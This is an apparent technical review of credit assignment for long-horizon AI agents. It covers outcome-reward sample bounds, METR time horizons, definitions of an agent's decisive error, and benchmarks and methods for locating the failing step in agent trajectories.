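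Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many more trajectories an agent needs when it sees only total rewards. With good coverage and rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when it sees the reward for each step. The difference is a factor of $H$, or roughly 100 times as many trajectories for a 100-step task. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor, using an example with only two actions per step and no randomness in the environment, so it must come from compressing many rewards into one number. With ranked pairs of trajectories, the number needed depends on task length in the same way, apart from constants that depend on how the preferences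 arise.

Ren and Xie also show that if the reward isn't a sum over steps, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a task of $H$ steps succeeds only when every step is right, like opening a combination lock, and the data contain random attempts. By their bound, a learner then needs at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. That is 256 for 10 steps and more than 260,000 for 20.

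This does not contradict Jia and colleagues. To describe the lock with a sum of step rewards, the situation has to include whether all steps so far were right. The best policy is always in a situation where they were all right, but random attempts reach such a situation after $H$ steps with probability only $2^{-H}$, so the data cover these situations poorly.

The lock is hard because random attempts get each step right only half the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, so its data contain plenty of successes. The exponential growth in difficulty is therefore a much more serious problem for an unreliable agent than for a reliable one, which may be one reason training on outcomes works better with a strong base model.

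### Detecting a fault from outcomes

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step was valid or contained a fault. The steps after it work the same way in both cases. As the process continues, the two cases become harder to tell apart, and the measure of how distinguishable they are shrinks at each step to at most a fraction $\eta$ of its previous size. The number of outcomes needed is at least

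$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two cases are immediately after step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the total error probability allowed for the test. The table uses Emadi's example values of $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$ and leaves out the factor $(1-\epsilon)^2$.

| Steps between the fault and the outcome | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
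| 50 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 380,000 |

With these values, a million outcomes are enough to detect faults up to about 110 steps back, and doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps. If $\eta$ is 0.7, a million outcomes are enough to detect faults only up to 32 steps back.

The signal fades because an agent that is off track may later recover, and one that is on track may make a new mistake. In the simplest version, which has only these two states, $\eta$ is about 0.9 if the agent has a 2.6% chance of switching at each step, whichever state it is in. If later steps fully preserve the difference between the two states, $\eta$ is 1 and the signal does not fade. For example, an irreversible payment to the wrong supplier will still determine the outcome 100 steps later.

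The bound applies to tests that use only outcomes, but a training method can also use the intermediate states of a trajectory. For example, it could first learn that a wrong name on the summary page usually leads to failure, then score the choice of account by whether it leads to such a page.

An intermediate check shortens the distance the signal has to travel. In the example above, checking a 100-step task every 25 steps would reduce the number of results needed for the hardest step from 380,000 to about 140. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best if the signal fades at the same rate throughout. Running more attempts in parallel is less effective, especially if their outcomes are correlated, perhaps because they all use the same unreliable server. With a correlation of 0.1, parallel attempts provide no more information than ten independent ones, however many are run.

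Emadi attributes the apparent contradiction between this result and the optimistic theorems to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with length in this setting. The results also concern different quantities. Jia and colleagues, and Ren and Xie, bound how much reward a learned policy loses, while Emadi bounds how easily someone can detect a fault, however little that fault matters. With the values in the table and a success rate near 50%, a fault 100 steps before the end changes the success rate by at most 0.08 percentage points. A policy that never learns about this fault therefore loses almost no reward, unless many such faults add up.

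An agent can also learn a good policy without anyone being able to explain a particular failure. In the invoice example, the agent learns to avoid the wrong account from averages over many attempts, but those averages do not show why a given payment failed. Explaining that failure requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in that attempt.

### Agents that finish week-long tasks

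The strongest argument against this pessimism is that agents trained largely on outcomes now complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later.

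METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact values are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth is better established than any single horizon. METR's report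 on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says in its full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Human time also doesn't measure how many steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people because they can often write a program in one go. Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

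METR's results also show that independent slips are a poor explanation of most failures. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same outcome only 3% of the time. The tasks GPT-5 always failed probably require something it cannot do, so greater care at each step would not be enough. GRPO would also get no signal from these tasks.

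These successes come mainly from work that a program can check. METR's original tasks have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. The November update includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. It adds that reinforcement learning is hard to use for work such as picking a research direction, because the criteria for success are vague or results take a long time to become clear. Among long tasks, those with good automatic checks therefore suit training on outcomes best.

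### How labs train for long tasks

Published training methods combine outcome rewards with several ways of making long tasks easier to learn. According to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, all three developers start from a strong base model, train it with the same tools and prompts it will use in the product, and run many attempts in parallel. They mainly reward outcomes that software can verify. For open-ended tasks, they also use generative reward models, which are language models that grade the agent's work.

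Starting from a strong model addresses both compounding errors and groups in which no attempt succeeds, because the agent can already do much of the work. The developers also reduce how much the agent has to handle at once. Chroma trains its search agent to delete retrieved documents it no longer needs. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that divides a complex task into subtasks and has several agents work on them in parallel. Each agent then has a shorter task, and an error in one agent's history need not affect the others.

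*KLong* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an academic example of training for extremely long tasks. The researchers generated thousands of long trajectories with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, split them into shorter pieces for imitation, and then used reinforcement learning in progressive stages. They also built grading criteria from published research papers, so an agent can be rewarded for reproducing part of a paper. These criteria are more detailed than a single pass or fail, but they apply to the result rather than to each action.

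Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 kept improving over a long period of reinforcement learning, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. On this pattern, outcome rewards can keep working, but each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

As tasks get longer, a single outcome becomes less informative, and researchers have mostly responded by adding signals for intermediate steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found this pattern in both training and evaluation when they classified 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*. They also found that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks with better software. So part of the growth in time horizons may come from better software rather than better training.

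The companies with the strongest models reveal much less about their methods than the developers of open models do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but removed most of what METR considered most informative before publication. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but the same reason for secrecy applies to training methods.

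The week-long tasks therefore show that training that relies heavily on outcomes can produce capable agents. How much of that ability came from outcomes alone is unclear, because the amount of feedback the best models received on single steps has not been made public.

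## What it means for one step to be the one that went wrong

The step that went wrong in a failed attempt could be the first incorrect step, the step that most reduced the chance of success, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the attempt, or the step after which success was no longer possible. These are often different steps.

### Four answers for one failed payment

Suppose an invoice payment fails as follows. The chances of success come from the earlier example, and submitting the payment ends the attempt.

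| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the invoice | 0.6 |
| 2 | Misreads the due date, which no later step uses | 0.6 |
| 3 | Selects the wrong account | 0.1 |
| 4 | Enters the amount and reference correctly | 0.1 |
| 5 | Reviews the summary page and overlooks the wrong name | 0 |
| 6 | Submits the payment | 0 |

The first incorrect step is step 2. Finding it requires only a standard for judging individual steps, but in this case the error made no difference.

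Value falls most at step 3, which has the lowest advantage, −0.5. Nobody observes these values directly. Zhang's survey describes an older approach that trains a model to predict the final reward from the steps so far and credits each step with the change in the prediction.

The point after which recovery is impossible depends on the agent. In the example, this agent always fails once it has overlooked the name, so it cannot recover after step 5. A more careful agent could still go back, so recovery becomes impossible for any agent only at step 6. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats finding the moment when failure became inevitable as part of diagnosing a failure.

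The decisive error is step 3, but this depends on how one reads its definition.

### The definition of a decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. It covers systems in which several agents take turns, so it specifies both the agent that made the mistake and the step $t$ at which it occurred. For a single agent, $t$ is enough.

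Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The error at step $t$ is decisive if this turns failure into success, and the earliest such step counts as the cause:

$$\Delta_t(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad t^*=\min\{t:\Delta_t(\tau)=1\}$$

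In the failed payment, the agent could have chosen the right account at step 3, noticed the name at step 5 or gone back at step 6. Any one of these corrections would have prevented the failure, and the earliest was at step 3.

Taken literally, however, the definition makes step 2 the decisive error, because the payment succeeds if someone corrects the due date and makes every later action correct. Any mistake meets the definition if success was still possible when the agent made it, so the decisive error would always be the first incorrect step. Zhang and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they say that not every mistake leads to failure and had annotators pick the most severe ones.

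Under a stricter definition, later actions can change only as much as the correction requires. Correcting the due date under this definition leaves the wrong account in place and the payment still fails, so step 3 is the decisive error. From here on, this report uses "decisive error" in this stricter sense.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the decisive error as the action that brings the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. This is closer to the point of no recovery, and step 3 would not qualify because the agent still had a 10% chance of success. *DCFA* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error both from mistakes that set off a cascade of faulty reasoning and from a complete list of errors.

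### Five hard cases

The table applies the four notions to variations on the payment. The last column shows when recovery becomes impossible for any agent.

| Case | First incorrect step | Largest fall in value | Decisive error | No recovery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account at step 3, repaired at step 5; missing reference at step 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong account and missing reference, both overlooked at step 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
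| Sound choice of account, unlucky result | None | None | 3, in hindsight | 6 |
| Two accounts with the same name, submitted at step 5 without a review | 5 | 5 | 3, in hindsight | 5 |
| The original six steps, but with a stronger agent | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Agents often repair their own errors. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed trajectories and found 381, or 7.6 per trajectory. Each trajectory had one critical error. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62%, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% were never repaired but did no harm. One example is a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

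In the repaired payment, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the agent picks the wrong account. Leaving out the reference lowers it only from 0.1 to about 0.05, because the attempt is already very likely to fail. The agent then notices the wrong name and fixes the account, which raises the value to perhaps 0.4. But it submits the payment without the reference, and the system rejects it. The missing reference is the decisive error, even though it caused the smallest fall in value of any mistake in the attempt.

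A repair can also come too late. If an agent spends 40 of its 50 allowed steps undoing a mistake, it may run out of steps before it finishes the task. Qi and colleagues therefore keep a repaired error as a candidate for the step that went wrong if the repair used more than half the trajectory. They don't automatically choose the earliest candidate, because the wasted steps may be unrelated to a later mistake that caused the failure.

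When two errors are each sufficient for failure, correcting only one doesn't help. In the second case, a proper review would have caught both, so the failed review is the decisive error under the strict definition. Without a review step, there would be no decisive error. Assigning blame by value is also lopsided, because most of the blame goes to whichever error comes first. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging each error's contribution over all possible orders. If success requires correcting both errors, each gets half the blame.

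When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to compare how directly each one explains the failure. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. The judge selects the comparison at step 16, as the human annotators did.

In the unlucky case, suppose the system marks one of the supplier's two accounts as current, but the bank closed that account an hour ago. Choosing it was the best decision given what the agent had read, but step 3 is still decisive by the formal test because the payment would have gone through if the agent had chosen the other account. The judge in *DeFA* also considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. The other account was available, but the agent had no reason to pick it. Training the agent to avoid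 accounts marked as current would make its decisions worse.

A missing check is hard to pin down because the trajectory contains no step for it. Suppose two suppliers have the same name and only the summary page shows their tax numbers. The agent picks one account and submits without looking at that page. It could not tell the accounts apart when it picked, so the mistake was submitting without checking. How much this lowered the chance of success depends on how well the agent would have checked. If it picks the wrong account half the time, would notice a mismatch one time in eight, and would then succeed with probability 0.8, skipping the check lowers the chance of success by $0.5\times0.125\times0.8=0.05$. If it would always notice a mismatch, the reduction is 0.4.

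Experts also disagree about what the agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agents to search the web first and the other accepts starting with code. Three experts independently annotated 289 trajectories and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that several answers can be valid at once.

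In the last case, suppose the stronger agent always succeeds after choosing the right account and notices a wrong one 95% of the time. Choosing the wrong account then lowers its chance of success only slightly, and the largest drop comes when it overlooks the name at step 5.

### Credit depends on the alternative and on who continues

Zhang makes this dependence explicit by defining the credit of an action $a$ in state $s$ as a difference between two expected rewards. In slightly simplified notation:

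$$\Delta(a;q,\rho)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,\rho]-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\big[\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a',\rho]\big]$$

$q$ specifies the alternative action used for comparison, and $\rho$ covers everything that happens afterwards, including which agent continues, the step limit, the grading and any randomness. The table shows the credit for choosing the wrong account.

| Alternative | Current agent continues | Stronger agent continues |
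|---|---|---|
| The current agent's average choice | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| The right account | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| Another wrong account | 0 | 0 |

The upper left entry is the advantage as defined earlier. The other numbers are also correct, but they measure different things. The current agent's continuations matter for its next update because they show what that agent will do after the action. Someone writing a report on a failed payment may care more about how a competent agent would have continued.

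### What a comparison can establish

Zhang proves that $\Delta$ can be measured by experiment. The experimenter restores the same state twice, takes the original action in one branch and the alternative in the other, and lets both continue under the same $\rho$. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, because each branch's reward is an unbiased estimate of its action's expected reward, and the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values.

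Unbiased does not mean precise. With the current agent continuing and independent randomness in the two branches, the right account gives the better result in 63% of pairs and the wrong one in 3%, while 34% are ties. The standard error after $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3+0.1\times0.9}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{n}}$$

or about 0.12 for 20 pairs, compared with a true difference of 0.6. Using the same random events in both branches can reduce this error without changing what the comparison measures.

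The restored state must include everything that affects the outcome. Feeding the recorded text back to the model does not restore a database that the agent has since changed. It may not even restore the model's internal state exactly, which adds noise. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by running branches that should be identical.

Without restoring states, the direction of an effect may be impossible to determine. Take the clerk from the earlier example, who always pays whichever of two accounts an unrecorded phone call names, each half the time. Two different worlds would produce exactly the same record:

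| World | Action | Call names account 1 | Call names account 2 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay account 1 | Works | Works | 100% |
| A | Pay account 2 | Fails | Works | 50% |
| B | Pay account 1 | Works | Fails | 50% |
| B | Pay account 2 | Works | Works | 100% |

The payments the clerk makes succeed in both worlds, so the records are identical. Yet choosing account 1 over account 2 raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points in world A and lowers it by 50 in world B. More records would not help distinguish the worlds, because the clerk never makes the payments whose results would differ.

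Records without restored states can be used to compare two actions if they meet two conditions. Among attempts in the same situation, the choice of action must not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the outcome, and both actions must occur. An agent's own attempts can meet the first condition, as explained earlier. Whether they meet the second depends on how often the agent returns to the same situation and acts differently.

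### Can outcome ranking locate the fault?

The argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. Each trajectory gets one label.
2. That label fits many possible faults.
3. Separating those faults requires trajectories that take different actions at the suspected step, starting from the same state.
4. Sampling whole trajectories rarely provides such comparisons on long tasks.

An 11-level grade provides more information than a pass-or-fail label, but still too little to identify one faulty step among 200. If the steps are equally likely to be at fault, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 200\approx7.6$ bits, while the label provides at most one bit and the grade at most 3.5. A grade can still narrow the search a lot if its parts match parts of the task. For example, if a purchase loses points only for the wrong colour, the agent probably went wrong when it chose the colour. DPO discards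 this information because it keeps only the order of the two rewards in a preference pair.

Pooling many trajectories weakens the second premise. Of the 120 invoice attempts, 90% of those that used the wrong account failed and 30% of those that used the right one did, which points to the choice of account. Ge and colleagues tested this idea by rerunning each failed task 20 times and scoring actions by how often they appeared in failed and successful runs. Their method ranked the annotated step first in 29% of 184 failures, compared with 14% for random guessing, so whole-trajectory outcomes contain some information about where the fault is.

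How one pools the data matters, though. The basic formula Ge and colleagues use averages two shares: how many failed runs contain the action, and how many runs with the action fail. On the 120 invoice attempts, it gives

$$\text{wrong account: }\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{18}{48}+\tfrac{18}{20}\right)\approx0.64\qquad\text{opening the invoice: }\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{48}{48}+\tfrac{48}{120}\right)=0.70$$

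so it would blame opening the invoice, which every attempt does. Their adjustments for how often an action occurs would widen the gap. Comparing failure rates between alternative actions avoids this problem.

Even exact average success rates don't show which failures a wrong step caused. Of the 20 attempts with the wrong account, 2 succeeded and 18 failed. With the right account, 14 of the 20 would have succeeded. Those 14 could include both, one or neither of the 2 actual successes, so the wrong account caused 12 to 14 of the 18 failures. The other 4 to 6 would have failed with the right account too.

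Agents can still learn despite this uncertainty, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone can be enough for long interactive tasks. In its main run on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a single update used 2,880 trajectories, from 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks. If only one of the 32 attempts at a task succeeds, it gets 31 times the weight of each failure, so the update for that task depends heavily on that attempt.

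The objection to the third premise is that a neural network can learn from similar states as well as identical ones. An agent that has paid thousands of different invoices may learn to compare names without ever seeing the same invoice twice. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show how much step-level information such training could leave in a model. For the best policy under the penalised objective behind DPO,

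$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$ and $V^*(s)$ the value before it, both including the penalty. Comparing the trained model with its reference therefore gives each action's advantage, even in a random environment, because $Q^*$ already averages over what might happen next.

The result assumes that training has found the best policy, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check for public models. They also tested the score on two small games where they had trained the model themselves. For each of 64 starting positions, they sampled 128 attempts and used the score to pick one. In Sokoban, where moves always have the same effect, the chosen attempt succeeded every time. In Frozen Lake, where the intended move works only 80% of the time, the chosen attempt succeeded far less often. This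 is expected if the score measures action quality, since an attempt made up of good moves can still fail by chance.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) also tested generalization in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* They scored steps using a language model's internal representations and a reference set of trajectories labelled only as failures. Later steps often look worse than the original mistake because the agent is trying to recover from it, so the method passes some of their score back to the earlier steps they depend on. With one of their two models, it found the step annotated as the decisive error in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. However, they tuned the method on a separate fifth of the trajectories with known decisive errors, so it didn't rely on outcome labels alone.

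Similarity helps only when the network can still distinguish cases that differ in a relevant way. It may treat two suppliers with nearly identical names as the same, which is the mistake it needs to learn to avoid.

The fourth premise is right that attempts tend to diverge on long tasks. If two attempts that have not yet diverged have a 90% chance of taking the same action at each step, they share all of their first 10 actions 35% of the time and all of their first 50 only 0.5% of the time. But two attempts can later reach the same state again, for instance by returning to the same web page. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* measured how many steps share their current state with at least one other step in the same group of attempts, and how many still do when their earlier states must match too.

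| What must match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 97% | 90% |
| Current state and one before | 77% | 59% |
| Current state and two before | 54% | 40% |
| Current state and four before | 19% | 9% |

Other measurements of exact matches in ALFWorld seem to conflict, probably because some count steps and others count distinct states. *GAGPO* (2026) found no match for only 4% to 7% of steps, while Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, report 30% to 36%, likely as a share of distinct states. If 35 of 100 states occur once and the other 65 occur ten times each, 35% of states but only 5% of steps (35 of 685) have no match. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, which counted distinct states, found that over 65% recurred.

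Two attempts that reach the same page may not be in the same state. The agent may have read different things on the way, and if it remembers them, it may have good reason to act differently. In the Hierarchy-of-Groups experiments, ignoring this history biased the estimates, though much less than giving every step the trajectory's score did. Training only on steps with fully matching histories failed because such steps were rare. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* points out that matching states also provide no signal if the outcomes are all the same.

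The objection is stronger in ALFWorld and WebShop because they have few distinct rooms and page types. An agent repairing software changes files and reads long outputs, so exact matches between states are probably much rarer after the first few steps. Fang and colleagues also expect exact matches to become rare in richer environments.

One pair of trajectories ranked by outcome cannot show which step went wrong. Many trajectories can show which actions tend to cause failure, provided the agent sometimes acts differently in situations that are similar enough in the ways that matter. These comparisons become scarce on long and varied tasks. Even when they are plentiful, they show an action's average effect but do not establish whether it caused a particular failure.

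## How well people and models find the decisive error

If someone marked the decisive error in every failed attempt, training could penalize that step alone. Experts can mark these errors, but they are slow and often disagree. Models are much faster, but the best methods find the expert-marked step about half the time on short runs and much less often on long ones.

### Labels from experts

Zhang, Yin and colleagues published their definition of a decisive error together with the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed trajectories from 127 multi-agent systems. For 126 of the trajectories, software assembled the team of agents, and these trajectories have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system whose agents have fixed roles, and average 52 steps.

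Labelling took 84 hours of expert work, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At that speed, people cannot label the failures from a large training run. If an agent fails in 40% of 32,000 attempts, labelling them all would take about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how far experts agree. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three agent systems. The experts first labelled failures independently, and their agreement on the step was 0.64 on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

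$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels were assigned by chance. A value of 0.64 therefore means that the experts disagreed 36% as much as expected by chance. They agreed somewhat more about which agent was responsible, with an alpha of 0.72. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Some runs have no single decisive step. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated Who&When cases and found sessions with several attempts at the same task. An agent might search for a supplier's bank details on a website, give up, and start again with a new plan that fails for a different reason. The formal definition places the decisive error in the first attempt, because correcting it would have completed the task. But the error in the last attempt explains the final answer at least as well.

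The records can also lack information needed to find the error. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the dataset's failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log.

The two benchmarks also use different rules for labeling errors. If a later component has the job of catching an error and misses it, TraceElephant labels the missed check. Suppose that at step 5 of the invoice payment, a separate reviewing agent overlooks the wrong supplier name. TraceElephant would label step 5, whereas under the strict definition the label would go to step 3, where the account was chosen. A method can therefore score differently on the two benchmarks without being better or worse at finding errors.

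### What models achieve

When Who&When appeared in 2025, the best method found the labelled step in 14.2% of cases and the responsible agent in 53.5%. Picking a step at random would be right about 10% of the time.

The original experiments used three simple methods. In the first, a model reads the whole run and names a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops when it finds an error. In the third, it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining run contains the error. *DeFA* tested all three with newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) and compared them with its own method. The table gives the range of step accuracy across the three models. The second benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), consists of failures made by inserting errors into successful runs. The comparison uses 300 of its text trajectories.

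| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro, text sample |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| One step at a time | 22–27% | 66–72% |
| Repeated halving | 32–38% | 64–70% |
| *DeFA* | 49–53% | 76–80% |

On Who&When, better models alone have improved accuracy little. A 2026 model that reads the whole run at once is barely more accurate than the best 2025 method. Most of the improvement comes from asking the model to work through the run in a more organised way.

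*DeFA* first has the model work out which later steps use the results of earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces each mistake back to its source and forward to its effects. Finally, it chooses the decisive error from the steps it has collected. Removing the traced connections from the final stage, while keeping the same steps, lowered accuracy with GLM-5.2 from 52.7% to 40.2%. Choosing among the collected steps is harder than collecting them. The collected steps included the labelled one 83.2% of the time, so the model failed to collect it in about 17% of cases and collected it but chose another step in about 30%.

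The decisive error is still hard to find in long runs. *DeFA* found the labelled step in only 17.2% of Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps. That figure is rough because there were only about 29 such runs, but the other methods did even worse.

If an answer within three steps of the label counts as correct, accuracy on Who&When rises to about 70% for *DeFA*, and to between 61% and 73% for a model that reads the whole run at once. This tolerance makes both methods look much better at finding the error than they are, because most Who&When runs have no more than ten steps, and the seven steps that count as correct can cover most of a run. A near miss is also not much use for training, since the step next to an error may be a good one.

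Models find the decisive error more often when the record is more complete. On TraceElephant, an agent that could browse the full record and was given the task's correct answer found the labelled step in about 30% of cases. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 17%. Letting the agent rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the step in about six more of the 220 failures. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

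### Why models blame late steps

Models often pick a step after the error because later steps can look worse than the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent submits code that loops over the results of a web search without checking whether there are any. The search returned none, so the program crashes. The expert label marks the step that submitted the code, but a method that scores each step separately picks the crash report.

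General-purpose models also tend to pick a step after the error when they are wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 to find the faulty step in 311 runs of 30 steps each. GPT-4.1 picked a step after the error in 87 of its 128 wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 105 of its 133. These picks were typically eight steps too late.

SOAP is the name of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, introduced earlier, for passing suspicion back to earlier steps. It needs a language model whose internal states are accessible, but that model need not be the one that ran the agent. The model reads each step together with the steps before it, and SOAP averages its internal states over the words of the step to get a list of numbers, $v_t$. It then looks for directions that describe how steps in other failed runs usually vary. Most steps in a failed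 run are ordinary, so a step that has little in common with these directions is suspicious. The first score is

$$S_t=\frac{1}{q(v_t)+\epsilon}$$

where $q(v_t)$ is the average squared projection of the step onto the chosen directions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The second stage uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text when it processes later text. If step $t$ directs a share $w_{i,t}$ of its attention to step $i$, the new score of step $i$ is

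$$\tilde S_i=S_i+\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}}$$

The fraction is the average suspicion score of the later steps that depend on step $i$, and $\gamma$ is its weight. On the short Who&When runs, SOAP worked best when $\gamma$ was 0.6 and each step passed its score only to the earlier step it attended to most.

Suppose the first scores in the failed invoice payment are 3 for choosing the wrong account, 4 for the final step, which contains the error message, and 1 for every other step. The final step attends most to the choice of account. If no other step does, the score for that choice rises to $3+0.6\times4=5.4$. The final step stays at 4 because nothing comes after it, so SOAP now correctly picks the choice of account.

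The table shows step accuracy with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, except in the last column, which shows the best of six prompting methods that used GPT-5, a much larger model.

| Test runs | Random guess | First score only | SOAP | Best method with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 12% | 39% | 48% | 49% |
| Who&When, long | 5% | 33% | 34% | 25% |
| TraceElephant, assembled teams | 9% | 33% | 36% | 26% |
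| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5% | 21% | 23% | 24% |

Passing suspicion back to earlier steps raised accuracy by eight percentage points on the short Who&When runs. Favouring earlier steps without using attention weights raised it by less than two, so the weights carry useful information there. On the other three sets, passing suspicion back gained one or two points, which could be chance because the test sets are small. Each of the three random splits has 29 long Who&When runs, for example, so one run changes a split's accuracy by 3.4 points. Most of SOAP's accuracy therefore comes from the first score. Either downstream contamination explains only some of the errors on long runs, or attention is a poor guide to which step caused which.

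SOAP is fast enough for training. Once its settings are fixed, it takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds per run on one graphics processor, so it could label the 12,800 failures from the earlier calculation in less than three hours.

### Making labels by inserting errors

Another way to get labels is to create the failures on purpose. *Who&When Pro* starts with a successful trajectory, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts an error there. If the task then fails, the location of the error is already known. The benchmark contains 12,326 such failures, 67 times as many as Who&When, and covers text, images and video.

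An error inserted into a successful run fits the definition of a decisive error well. Every step before it comes from the successful run, and that run shows that a different action at the same point led to success, so no expert has to guess what would have happened without the error.

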